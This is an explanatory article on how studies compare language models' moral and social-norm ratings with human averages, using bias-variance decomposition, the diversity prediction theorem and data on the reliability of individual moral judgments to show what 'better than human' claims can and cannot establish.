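# Bias and variance in individual moral judgment: why a system close to the population mean beats most people

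## What is compared when a model is said to judge better than people

In a rating study, many people judge the same short descriptions of behaviour, called items, by picking a number on a scale. Psychologists average the ratings for each item to measure how wrong, or how fitting, people in a given society think the act is. In recent years, researchers have given the same items to large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to write replies to requests) and compared the models' ratings with the human averages. Some of these comparisons have led to the claim that a model judges better than most people, or even all of them.

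### How a rating study works

*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* (Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova, 2023) reports a study that later became a test for language models. The researchers listed 37 everyday behaviours, such as shouting, flirting and playing cards, and 15 situations, such as on a bus, in church and at a job interview. They asked 555 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants, how appropriate each behaviour would be in a situation. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

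Pairing every behaviour with every situation gives 555 items, which happens to equal the number of respondents. Each person rated only 50 items, made up of ten behaviours in five situations. Simple division would give 50 ratings per item, but *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), which used these ratings to test models, gives the figure as about 40. Kissing at the movies averaged 4.57 and reading in class 7.89.

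Studies of moral judgment use the same design with different items and a different scale. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, had 727 Americans rate 144 moral scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral), and compared the models' ratings with the average human rating for each scenario.

The 4.57 for kissing at the movies is a sample mean, the average rating from the forty or so people who rated that item. Another forty people would have produced a slightly different number. The researchers want to know the population mean, which is the average rating the item would get if it were rated by everyone in a stated population, here people living in the United States. The sample mean estimates the population mean, and the standard error measures how far off that estimate is likely to be. Halving the standard error takes four times as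 many raters. Strimling and colleagues report a median standard error of 0.32 points across the 555 items. If the raters were a random draw from the population, about two thirds of averages with that standard error would lie within 0.32 points of the population mean.

More raters do not help if they come from the wrong population. The 555 respondents were volunteers on one website, and 56% of them were liberals. The choice of population also matters. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* gives a separate average for each behaviour, situation and society, each based on between 1 and 217 ratings, so some of these averages are a single person's opinion. It also gives a global average over 71 societies, and a model could be close to that figure but far from the average in any particular country.

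### Measuring distance from the average

Researchers call the distance between a rating and the standard its error. The term is a little misleading, because someone who thinks white lies are harmless, and knows that most people disagree, has a large error on that item without having made a mistake about anything.

In the invented example in the table below, five people rate three acts from 0 (very wrong) to 9 (very right). The bottom row shows each act's average rating, which serves as the answer key.

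| | Eating a colleague's lunch | Praising a friend's bad haircut | Handing in a lost wallet | MAE | MSE | Correlation with the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 0.68 |
| Clara | 1 | 6 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Dov | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1.67 | 4.33 | 0.40 |
| Edith | 1 | 5 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.99 |
| **Average** | **2** | **5** | **7** | | | |

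Take Ben. He gave 3, 8 and 6 where the averages are 2, 5 and 7, so he was 1 too high, 3 too high and 1 too low. His mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the direction of each miss and averages the sizes: 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and 5 divided by 3 is 1.67. For his mean squared error (MSE), square each miss before averaging: 1 + 9 + 1 = 11, and 11 divided by 3 is 3.67. In general, for a person who gives ratings *x* to *n* items whose averages are *m*,

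$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - m_i| \qquad\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - m_i)^2$$

Both formulas remove the plus and minus signs so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Dov was 3 too high on the lunch, 2 too low on the haircut and exactly right on the wallet. With the signs kept, his average error is only a third of a point, although he has the largest MSE of the five. Signed differences are useful for finding a slant. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) subtracts the average human rating from the model's rating on each item, and finds that models on average rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. This does not measure accuracy, because a model that was far too harsh on half the items and too lenient by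 the same amount on the other half would average zero.

MAE is easier to read because it is in points on the scale. MSE gives more weight to large misses, and it splits exactly into a part that people share and a part that is personal. The choice of measure can change who comes last, as it does here, where Ana is last by MAE and Dov is last by MSE. A statement such as "closer than 90% of people" therefore needs a named measure.

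Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together, regardless of their average level or spread. Ana rated every item exactly two points below its average, so her correlation with the averages is a perfect 1.00, even though her MAE is the worst in the table.

Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (July 2023) that ratings from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings on 464 moral scenarios, which included yelling at a server and stealing a parking space. A later study, led by Matthew Grizzard, tested the same version of GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o against average ratings from 940 people on 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were again high, but the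 models' ratings differed clearly from the human averages in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Exaggerating ratings in this way keeps the acts in the same order, so the correlation can stay high even when almost every rating has more error.

The same summary emphasizes that one model used only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other used sixteen, while the human ratings had 57 different values. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the human ratings are averages over many people, which can be fractions. A single person answering in whole numbers on a nine-point or ten-point scale couldn't produce 57 different values either.

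Eriksson and colleagues averaged the ratings of liberals and conservatives separately for each of the 37 behaviours and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two groups. The groups therefore put the behaviours in nearly the same order, but the correlation doesn't measure whether one group was stricter overall. Correlation and MAE can also rank models differently. Strimling and colleagues found that GPT-5's ratings correlated more strongly with the human averages than GPT-4.5's did, but were farther from them by MAE.

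### Three meanings of "better than human"

"Better than human" can mean that a model's judgments are closer to the average than a typical respondent's, that they are closer than every respondent's, or that they are better than the average itself. These claims need quite different evidence.

Suppose a model rates the three acts in the table 3.2, 6.2 and 5.8. It misses each average by 1.2 points, so its MAE is 1.2. That is closer than Ana, Ben and Dov manage, though not as close as Clara or Edith, and the model can fairly be said to beat the typical respondent. (Measured by MSE it also passes Edith.)

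*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) makes a similar claim about a related task, labelling texts according to whether they express moral concerns such as care or loyalty. Nearly 700 people had labelled the texts. Because the labels were not ratings on a scale that could be averaged, Skorski and Landowska used everyone's labels to estimate the most probable correct label for each text, giving more weight to annotators who seemed more reliable. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) typically ranked in the top 25% of annotators when measured against these estimated labels. The estimates are more refined than a plain average, but they are still a collective human judgment, and the models came closer to it than most individuals did.

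Beating every respondent is harder. A model that answered 2.5, 4.5 and 7.5 would do so in the table, because it would miss each average by half a point and nobody there is that close. Strimling and colleagues claim that GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025 that OpenAI has since retired, had a lower MAE than any of their 555 respondents. How impressive such a result is depends partly on how many people the model is compared with. Beating the six trained coders who labelled the Reddit comments in one of the collections that Skorski and Landowska used would be less impressive than beating 555 people.

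No model can be shown to be better than the average when the average is also the answer key. If the averages on three items are 2, 5 and 7, scoring them against that key gives an error of zero on every item, so MAE and MSE are both zero. No model can score below zero, and a model can match it only by reproducing the averages exactly.

Worse, the test would fail to detect a model that really was better. Suppose the correct ratings, by some standard that all five people would accept on reflection, are 2.5, 4.5 and 7.5. Then the model in the last example is right every time, and the average is always off by half a point. The test would still give the model an error of 0.5 and the average an error of 0, because it counts any departure from the key as error, even one toward the truth. Psychologists have faced the same objection for years when they score tests of emotional intelligence by closeness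 to the group's answers, because this penalizes test-takers who are wiser than the group.

Researchers can test a weaker claim, that a model is closer to the population mean than the average of a small group of raters is. To show this, they need a second, larger sample whose average serves as the answer key, and no model can then score better than that average.

Anyone who claims that a model judges better than people do collectively needs a standard other than people's average judgment. Skorski and Landowska used one on a small scale. They suspected that the annotators had missed moral content, so they asked an independent expert to review posts in which the models had found substantially more of it than people had. The expert sided with the models in most cases. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is limited to one expert's judgment, and the choice of posts leaves out cases where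 people saw something that the models missed.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people without using an average. In the study, 590 people compared written answers to moral cases two at a time and said, among other things, which answer better picked out the morally important features. A model's answer can win or lose such a comparison, and the method sets no upper limit on how well a model can do. On twelve cases from published work, none of the six models did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five questions put to the assessors. On new cases, written so that irrelevant detail hid the important features, several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. The assessors' preferences are also human opinions, so this standard differs from the average but isn't final. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues still give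 a good reason for wanting it. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematics questions would not be good at mathematics, because it would reproduce their common mistakes.

### Two different tasks

People and models in these comparisons are sometimes given different tasks. Eriksson and colleagues asked respondents how appropriate a behaviour would be. Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating American respondents would give, then scored both the respondents and the model against that average, although only the model had been told to estimate it.

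The authors acknowledge this and defend the comparison. They argue that a judgment of appropriateness mostly reports a norm the person believes others share, rather than personal taste, so each respondent is in effect estimating the norm too. That seems about right for belching in an elevator, but it is much less convincing for moral questions, where people can know the majority view and reject it. Even in matters of etiquette, a person may think a rule is silly and rate accordingly. The authors suggest the obvious remedy of having people predict the group average as well. Until someone does that with these items, the ranking compares a model's predictions of opinion with people's own opinions.

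Some of the advantage therefore comes from the way the test is built. One person's rating reflects that person's tastes and habits with the scale, most of which cancel out in an average over forty people, so anything near the average has an advantage over an individual. But to get near the average, a model must still have learned which behaviours people rate low and which they rate high. Across the 15 situations, fighting averages 0.71 and drinking water 7.70. When a model outranks most respondents, how much of its rank is due to the design of the test, and how much to what the model has learned?

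## Splitting one person's error into shared bias and personal variance

Of the five people in the invented example, Ben was the most lenient about praising a friend's bad haircut. He rated it 8, and the average was 5. One point of that three-point gap probably reflects his general leniency, because his ratings of the three acts were, on average, a point above the group's. Suppose he rated this act again on many different days, and those ratings averaged 7. Then another point of the gap comes from a settled leniency about this act, and the last point comes from the day he happened to answer.

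### What goes into one rating

The same sum can be written for any person *p* who rates item *i* on day *t*:

$$x_{pit} = m_i + L_p + P_{pi} + O_{pit}$$

Here *m* is the population mean of the item. The level difference *L* is how much higher or lower this person rates everything than other people do. The pattern difference *P* is how much further the person departs from others on this particular item. The occasion difference *O* is the gap between today's rating and the one the person usually gives.

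Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the names level, pattern and occasion noise in *Noise* (2021). Their book is largely about professionals, such as judges and insurance underwriters, who reach different decisions on the same case. "Noise" is a fair word when a defendant's sentence depends on which judge was free that day. It suits moral ratings less well, and "personal variance" doesn't assume that anything has gone wrong.

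All three differences average zero by construction. If people's level differences averaged +0.3, the population mean would be 0.3 higher than stated, and subtracting the correct mean would make them average zero. The personal variance of an item, *V*, is the average squared distance between people's ratings of it and its population mean. Averaged over all items, *V* is the sum of the variances of the three differences.

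In the five-person example, the personal variance averages 2.93 over the three acts. Level differences account for 1.07 of it, and the remaining 1.87 combines pattern and occasion. Ana's error is all level. Dov's is almost all pattern and occasion, since he was too lenient about the stolen lunch and too strict about the haircut. Each person rated each act only once, so we can't tell whether Dov is always relaxed about stolen lunches or was in a good mood when he rated this one. To separate pattern from occasion, researchers have to ask the same people again.

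### The average individual's squared error

Now score people against some standard *s* for an item. It could be the population mean, an expert's verdict or anything else. One person's error is *x* − *s*, and adding and subtracting the population mean leaves it unchanged:

$$x - s = (x - m) + (m - s)$$

The first bracket is personal, and the second is the same for everyone. Squaring both sides gives

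$$(x - s)^2 = (x - m)^2 + 2(x - m)(m - s) + (m - s)^2$$

Next, average over everyone in the population. The first term becomes *V*. The last stays as it is, because it doesn't vary between people. In the middle term, 2(*m* − *s*) is also the same for everyone, so it multiplies the average of *x* − *m*. That average is zero, because people's distances above the mean exactly balance their distances below it. The middle term therefore vanishes:

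$$\text{average of } (x - s)^2 = (m - s)^2 + V$$

The average squared error across individuals equals the squared shared bias plus the personal variance. *Noise* calls this the error equation. The proof holds for a distribution of any shape, and it doesn't require *s* to be correct in any sense.

Since (*m* − *s*)² can't be negative, the average individual's squared error is at least *V*, and it equals *V* only when the standard is the population mean. Individuals therefore do better on average against the population mean than against any other standard, though anything close to the mean does far better than they do.

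### The error of an average of several people

Suppose a researcher draws *n* people at random and averages their ratings of one item. Write *d* for each person's distance from the population mean. The group's average misses the population mean by the average of these distances, and its squared miss is

$$\left(\frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{\text{the } n \text{ squares } d_j^2 \;+\; \text{all the products } d_j d_k}{n^2}$$

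Over many such groups, each square averages *V*, which makes *nV* in total. If the people are independent, each product averages zero, because knowing that one person is above the mean gives no information about whether the next one is. That leaves *nV*/*n*², or *V*/*n*. The shared bias goes through the calculation untouched, so

$$\text{expected squared error of an } n\text{-person average} = (m - s)^2 + \frac{V}{n}$$

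A sample mean used as an answer key is itself an average of this kind, so it has an error of its own. In the everyday-norms study, where about forty people rated each item, the median standard error was 0.32. Squaring that gives 0.10. A program that somehow knew every population mean exactly would still have a squared error of about 0.10 on a typical item, if the respondents were a random draw. The respondents themselves get a slight advantage, since each one's own rating is part of the key. With forty raters that lowers their expected squared error by one fortieth, or 2.5%, which is too little to matter much. (Both figures are calculations from the published numbers, not results that the study reports.)

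### The same five people under two standards

Ana, Ben, Clara, Dov and Edith each stand for a fifth of a large population, so the population means are exactly 2, 5 and 7. The ratings 4, 3 and 9 serve as an outside standard. They might be the view of a moralist who cares more about honesty than the five do and less about the sandwich. The arithmetic works whether or not anyone accepts this view. The table gives mean squared errors over the three acts, calculated from the invented ratings.

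| | Against the population means (2, 5, 7) | Against the outside standard (4, 3, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.00 | 10.67 |
| Ben | 3.67 | 11.67 |
| Clara | 1.00 | 6.33 |
| Dov | 4.33 | 1.67 |
| Edith | 1.67 | 4.33 |
| **Average individual** | **2.93** | **6.93** |
| Average of 5 random people (expected) | 0.59 | 4.59 |
| Average of 40 random people (expected) | 0.07 | 4.07 |
| Average of the whole population | 0 | 4.00 |

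The population mean differs from the outside standard by two points on every act, so the squared bias is 4, and each figure from the average individual downward is 4 higher on the right than on the left. Averaging forty people removes nearly all the personal variance under either standard, but under the outside standard it leaves a squared error of 4.07, which adding another thousand people would barely reduce.

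Dov ranks last of the five on the left and first on the right, where he also does much better than the average of the entire population. A model that answered 2, 5 and 7 would have a perfect score on the left but would score worse than Dov on the right.

When error is measured against the population mean, *m* and *s* are the same number, so the shared bias is zero by definition. All of an individual's error then comes from differences in level, pattern and occasion. The average individual's squared error of 2.93 is therefore the variance of people's ratings. It measures how much people disagree, and it would be the same whether they were wise or foolish, as long as they disagreed equally.

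People confuse the two standards partly because the formulas are identical and partly because the best-known examples of crowd wisdom use an outside standard. In 1907 Francis Galton analysed a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, in which visitors guessed the weight of an ox and were judged against its measured weight. *Leveraging Diversity*, a set of lecture slides by Page, splits the guesses' average squared error of 2,956.0 into 2,955.4 of spread and 0.6 of squared bias. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, and the average of all the guesses was off by less than one. Averaging worked so well because the visitors had almost no shared bias about that ox, which could have been different with other visitors or another ox.

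The average forecast often fails to beat most individuals. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined almost 10,000 rounds of forecasting from a long-running American survey in which economists predict quantities such as gross domestic product. The average forecast beat every individual in fewer than 2% of the rounds and most individuals in fewer than 70%. They then replaced the economists with simulated forecasters whose errors scattered evenly around the true value. The simulated forecasters' average beat most of them in practically every round.

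Reia and Fontanari treat such unbiased forecasters as a theoretical construct, because a forecaster whose guesses centre on the truth must in some sense already know it. But when the answer key is the population mean, the respondents as a group are unbiased whatever they believe. A study that scores them this way has in effect replaced the economists with the simulation's unbiased forecasters. Its finding that the average outperforms individuals was guaranteed before anyone answered, so it can't be evidence that the average is wise. In a town where most people thought left-handedness wicked, the average of forty residents would be very close to the town's mean, and the few tolerant residents would have the largest errors.

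It is easy to read language models' scores the same way. GPT-4.5 came closer to the American averages than any of the 555 respondents, which was evidence that it could locate those averages. The result had no bearing on *m* − *s* for any standard *s* other than the averages themselves, so it was not evidence of whether the averages were any good.

The shared bias is zero only if the raters come from the population whose averages form the answer key. If Swedes were scored against American averages, their shared bias on each item would be the gap between the two countries' means. A sample with too many liberals would also have a shared bias if it were scored against the average for all Americans.

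### When people's errors are correlated

The *V*/*n* term depends on independence, which real groups often lack. Their members may have discussed the question, or all answered on the morning of the same scandal. The products of their distances from the mean then no longer average zero. Call their average *C*, the covariance. There are *n*(*n* − 1) products in the sum, so the squared error becomes

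$$(m - s)^2 + \frac{V}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,C$$

Page gives the same formula. As the group grows, the middle term shrinks toward zero but the last term grows toward *C*, so adding people cannot reduce the error below a certain level.

Even a mild correlation between group members' errors makes their average much less accurate. Suppose that any two members' distances from the mean correlate at 0.2, with *V* at 2.93 as before. The average of forty people's judgments then has an expected squared error of 0.65 against the population mean, instead of 0.07. That is slightly worse than the average of five independent people, and a million people with the same correlation would only match those five.

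A shared tilt can count as covariance or as bias, depending on which parts of a study we imagine repeating. If researchers picked a new recruitment website at random for each study, the political leaning of a site's users would appear as covariance between the people recruited there. If they always used the same website, its leaning would be a bias of their method. Recruiting more people from that website would not remove the leaning in either case.

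Researchers also use "correlated errors" to mean errors that rise and fall together from one item to the next. Measured against the table's outside standard, the population mean is two points too low on the lunch, two too high on the haircut and two too low on the wallet. Those misses are part of everyone's error, so two strangers' errors will tend to move together over the three acts. This correlation comes from the shared bias, so adding a covariance term for it would count that bias twice.

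Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured correlation across items among 15 language models that had estimated the probabilities of events on a prediction market, a site where people bet on what will happen. Douven used older questions to fit a statistical formula for weighting the models, then tested it on 94 questions that were resolved too late for any of the models to have seen the outcomes. The weighted formula had a mean squared error of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain average of the models.

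The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were unlike the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), and they had almost no relation to how accurate each model was alone. A correlation over only fifteen models is weak evidence. The drop in error is stronger evidence, and it may be partly due to the negative weights that nine of the models got, which let the formula subtract mistakes the models shared. Unlike a plain average, the formula could do this, but only because it was fitted to questions with known outcomes, which moral ratings don't have.

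### Where the identity comes from

*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) derives the split for neural networks, which are programs that learn a rule from examples. Training sets take the place of people, and a network gives somewhat different answers depending on which set it is trained on. Its bias is the gap between its average answer, over all the training sets it might have received, and the right answer. Its variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The proof is the same as the one above, including the middle term that vanishes.

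Where one input can go with several outputs, Geman and colleagues treat the average output for that input as the right answer, and they show that no other prediction has a smaller expected squared error. The dilemma in their paper's title is that reducing bias tends to increase variance, and vice versa. A network flexible enough to learn almost anything has little bias, but its answers depend heavily on the examples it happened to get. A fixed rule that ignores the examples has no variance, but probably a large bias.

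Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, applied the idea to several networks whose answers are averaged. They averaged over the networks actually in the group, not over training sets that might have occurred, and moved one term to the other side:

$$\text{squared error of the average} = \text{average squared error} - \text{spread around the average}$$

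In the five-person table, this is 4.00 = 6.93 − 2.93. This form of the identity holds exactly for any group, without random sampling or independence, because the spread is measured around that group's own average. They called the spread "ambiguity". *Generating Accurate and Diverse Members of a Neural-network Ensemble*, a conference paper from the same year, renamed it "diversity".

The equation became known as the Diversity Prediction Theorem after Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, presented it under that name in his 2007 book *The Difference*. In his wording, crowd error equals average error minus diversity. Because diversity is subtracted from error, this seems to imply that a group that wants to be accurate should recruit people who disagree.

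But the quantities on the right of the equation can't be changed separately. Suppose two people answer 4 and 6 when the correct answer is 5. Their average is exactly right, and their diversity is 1. If someone who answers 9 replaces the second person, diversity rises to 6.25, but the average individual squared error rises further, from 1 to 8.5, and the pair's average is now 1.5 too high. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example in which diversity more than triples and the crowd's squared error becomes over forty times larger. He also points out that the equation is a form of Pythagoras's theorem, with crowd error and diversity as the squares on the two short sides and average error as the square on the long one. Increasing diversity doesn't by itself reduce crowd error, just as lengthening one short side doesn't shorten the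 other.

A crowd can be both very diverse and very wrong if its average error is even larger than its diversity. Romaniega also quotes a lecture in which Page mistakenly said that a crowd needs low diversity to go badly wrong. In a later book, *The Diversity Bonus*, Page correctly warned against choosing a group for its diversity alone, because such a group must also have a high average error.

Some critics of the theorem have made mistakes too. The theorem is an identity, so no experiment can contradict it, but Nobre and Fontanari (2020) described their findings in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* as a disagreement with it. They asked people to guess how many candies a jar held, how long a strip of paper was and how many pages a book had, and found no significant correlation between diversity and crowd error. This result does count against the causal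 claim that more diversity makes a crowd more accurate.

Later that year, Reia and Fontanari correctly blamed an "unfounded interpretation" of the theorem. In their forecasting data, the crowd's error tended to be larger when forecasts were more spread out. One likely reason is that hard questions increase both. Forecasts four quarters ahead were about four times as dispersed as forecasts for the current quarter, and the crowd's error was about three times as large.

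A separate objection concerns the choice of squared error. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the theorem as a rearrangement of the bias-variance equation and connects the advantage of averaging to the convexity of squared error, which means roughly that each extra point of error adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before. Mean absolute error is also convex, so an average still does at least as well as its members do on average, but the error no longer splits exactly into bias and variance. With other scoring rules, averaging can do harm. Suppose an answer counts as right only if it is within one point of the standard. If the standard is 8, and half the people answer 8 while the other half answer 2, then half of them are right, but their average of 5 is wrong.

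The identity is still useful as bookkeeping because, as Krogh and Vedelsby noticed, the spread can be calculated without knowing the right answer and sets a minimum for the members' average squared error. They used this to let five networks choose their own training examples. At each step the networks received the example, out of 800 candidates, on which they disagreed most, and they learned a simple test function significantly better than networks given random examples. Strong disagreement guarantees a large average error, though Krogh and Vedelsby also noted that members can agree closely and still have a large one. Researchers can therefore measure personal variance from the ratings alone, but they must choose a standard of correctness to measure shared bias.

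## How far individuals' moral ratings spread around the average

Whether a given amount of personal variance is large depends on how far apart the items' average ratings are. Almost anyone's ratings are a good guide to the averages when people differ by half a point about acts whose averages lie five points apart, but one person's ratings are nearly useless when people differ by two points and the averages lie half a point apart.

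Write *B* for the variance of the items' population means, and *V* for the personal variance as before. The share of the variance in individual ratings that comes from differences between items is then

$$\text{single-rater reliability} = \frac{B}{B + V}$$

In the five-person example, the averages of 2, 5 and 7 have a variance of 4.22, and *V* is 2.93, so the reliability is 0.59. Ratings of real moral cases tend to be less reliable than that.

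### Outrage, punishment and dollars

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, studied how people set punitive damages, the money a court orders a wrongdoer to pay as punishment on top of compensation. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment for a legal audience. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each person ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company. Each case had one version with a large company and one with a medium-sized company, and four cases also varied how badly the customer was hurt, which made 28 versions in all. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. A second group rated how severely the company should be punished, also from 0 to 6, and a third named a sum in dollars.

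Sunstein and colleagues averaged the punishment ratings separately for men and women, for three ethnic groups, and for people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. These groups put the 28 cases in almost the same order, with a median correlation of 0.99, which the researchers call a remarkable moral consensus. But averaging removes most of the variation between individuals, so this correlation doesn't measure how closely two individuals agree.

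Their simulated juries better address that question. For each case, they drew twelve responses at random and took the median as the jury's verdict. They repeated this with a fresh draw and correlated the two sets of verdicts across the 28 cases. The typical correlation was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollar amounts.

We can use these correlations to estimate how much individual jurors vary. If a verdict is the average of twelve people's ratings, its personal variance is *V*/12, and two sets of juries should correlate at *B*/(*B* + *V*/12). Setting this equal to 0.89 makes *V* about 1.48 times *B*. Cases (*B*) then account for 1/2.48, or 40%, of the variance in individual punishment ratings, and people (*V*) for the other 60%. The same calculation gives 36% for cases and 64% for people in outrage ratings, and 6% and 94% in dollar awards.

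These shares are estimates from the published correlations, and they treat each jury's median as if it were a mean. Sunstein and colleagues report that using means instead changes little for outrage and punishment but makes dollar awards even less predictable. They also simulated juries of 30, and the resulting correlations (0.95 for outrage, 0.97 for punishment and 0.80 for dollar awards) imply that cases account for 39%, 52% and 12% of the variance, respectively. The punishment share could thus be between 40% and about half, while the dollar share is small by either estimate.

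The consensus between the groups is real, but it is between their averages, so it can be almost perfect even though more than half of the variance in outrage ratings, and perhaps in punishment ratings, is personal. If the researchers split their sample evenly between the three questions and between the versions of each story, then 37 to 75 men rated each version for punishment, and about as many women. Even with 60% personal variance, the average ratings of two random groups of that size should correlate at 0.96 to 0.98. The actual correlation between men and women was 0.974.

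Jurors who agree about a company's behaviour can still name very different sums, because they have no shared standard for what a moderately bad case is worth. One juror may start at $100,000 and another at $5 million, and both may then triple the figure for a case that seems three times as bad. For the case that drew the highest punishment ratings, the middle 95% of simulated juries' awards ran from $500,000 to $15 million. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that such answers express attitudes more than economic preferences, which would explain why people find it so hard to put a number on them.

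Juries' punishment ratings predicted the community's dollar awards better than individual juries' dollar awards did. Sunstein and colleagues took the median award of all respondents to a case as the community's view. Punishment juries' verdicts typically correlated with that median at 0.77, and dollar juries' verdicts at 0.69. When the researchers converted punishment ratings into dollars with a formula fitted to the whole sample, the typical error fell by more than half.

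### The same people a week later

Some of the personal variance comes from people rating the same case differently at different times. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured this in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* using six sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which one person must die so that five others can live. Participants rated whether the agent should act, from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "Neither". Six to eight days later they rated the same stories again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. The analysis covered 288 people, nearly all of them British.

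Participants changed 49% of their ratings. The average change was almost two points, and 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the other way. The correlation between people's first and second ratings of a single dilemma averaged 0.66.

That correlation estimates the share of the personal variance that repeats, which is due to level and pattern. The remaining 34% is due to occasion. When 241 of the participants rated the dilemmas a third time, a week later, the correlation with their second ratings was 0.74, which puts the occasion part at 26%. So between a quarter and a third of the spread on an item like this comes from people's answers changing from week to week.

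The sizes of the changes also give the spread in points. The variance of a change between two occasions is twice the occasion variance. Averaged over everyone, including those who didn't change, the squared change was about 2.6, so the occasion variance is about 1.3. If that is 34% of *V*, then *V* is about 3.8, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is just under two points. The ratings were spread almost as widely as numbers picked at random from 1 to 7, which would have a variance of 4.0. People weren't answering at random, though, since their ratings a week apart correlated at 0.66.

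A correlation alone can be misleading, as it is for Transplant, one of the six dilemmas. Only 30% of participants changed their rating of it, far fewer than for any other dilemma, yet its correlation of 0.61 was below average. By the same calculation, its standard deviation was 1.7 points, compared with 1.9 to 2.1 for the others. Because participants differed less from one another about Transplant, the same amount of change in individual ratings makes up a larger share of the spread and lowers the correlation more.

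Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found few signs that these people were changing their minds for good reasons. About 16% of participants said that thinking about a dilemma, or discussing it, had changed their mind, and they accounted for only about 17% of the changes between the first two rounds. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflection were at best weakly related to who changed.

The researchers also expected reasoned changes to last, but people who had changed a rating once had about three times the odds of changing it again. This is weaker evidence against lasting change than it looks, because the analysis counted any further change without checking whether it reversed the first. Some of the instability may also be measurement error, such as hesitation between a 5 and a 6.

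Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that their 0.66 matches the result of an earlier experiment by Helzer and colleagues (2017), who asked people for yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. The match is partly a coincidence, because Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over the five answers, and averaging cancels some of the day-to-day variation. The correlation for a single answer could have been well below 0.66.

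Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that people's ratings of dilemmas were about as stable as their answers to two moral questionnaires by three different measures, even though dilemmas are hard by design. Nobody asked the mock jurors twice, so their consistency is unknown. If they were as changeable as the people who rated the dilemmas, roughly 40% of the variation in their punishment ratings would come from the case, 40% from lasting differences between jurors and 20% from the occasion.

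### Why the figures differ

The table combines these measurements with one from *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 400 rules of thumb about social and moral behaviour, each rated by 50 Americans. The raters guessed how many people would agree with each rule, choosing from five options ranging from "under 1%" to "over 90%". All entries except the figure for the rules of thumb are calculated from published results.

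| Study | What people judged | Scale | Single-rater reliability | Standard deviation within an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein and colleagues | Outrage, 28 cases | 0 to 6 | 0.36–0.39 | – |
| Sunstein and colleagues | Punishment, 28 cases | 0 to 6 | 0.40–0.52 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Sunstein and colleagues | Damages, 28 cases | Dollars, no upper limit | 0.06–0.12 | – |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Action in 6 dilemmas | 1 to 7 | – | 1.7–2.1 |
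| Galarnyk and colleagues | Agreement with 400 rules | 5 options | About 0 | – |

Galarnyk and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.032, which is effectively zero. Alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For numerical ratings, it is close to the single-rater reliability. With a full set of 50 ratings for every rule, alpha should not fall below about −0.02. Missing answers may explain why the reported value is slightly lower.

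A reliability of zero could equally mean that the raters had no common view or that the rules hardly differed. If every rater expects about three quarters of people to accept almost any rule, the ratings will vary as much within a rule as between rules, and the reliability will be near zero even if the raters differ only slightly.

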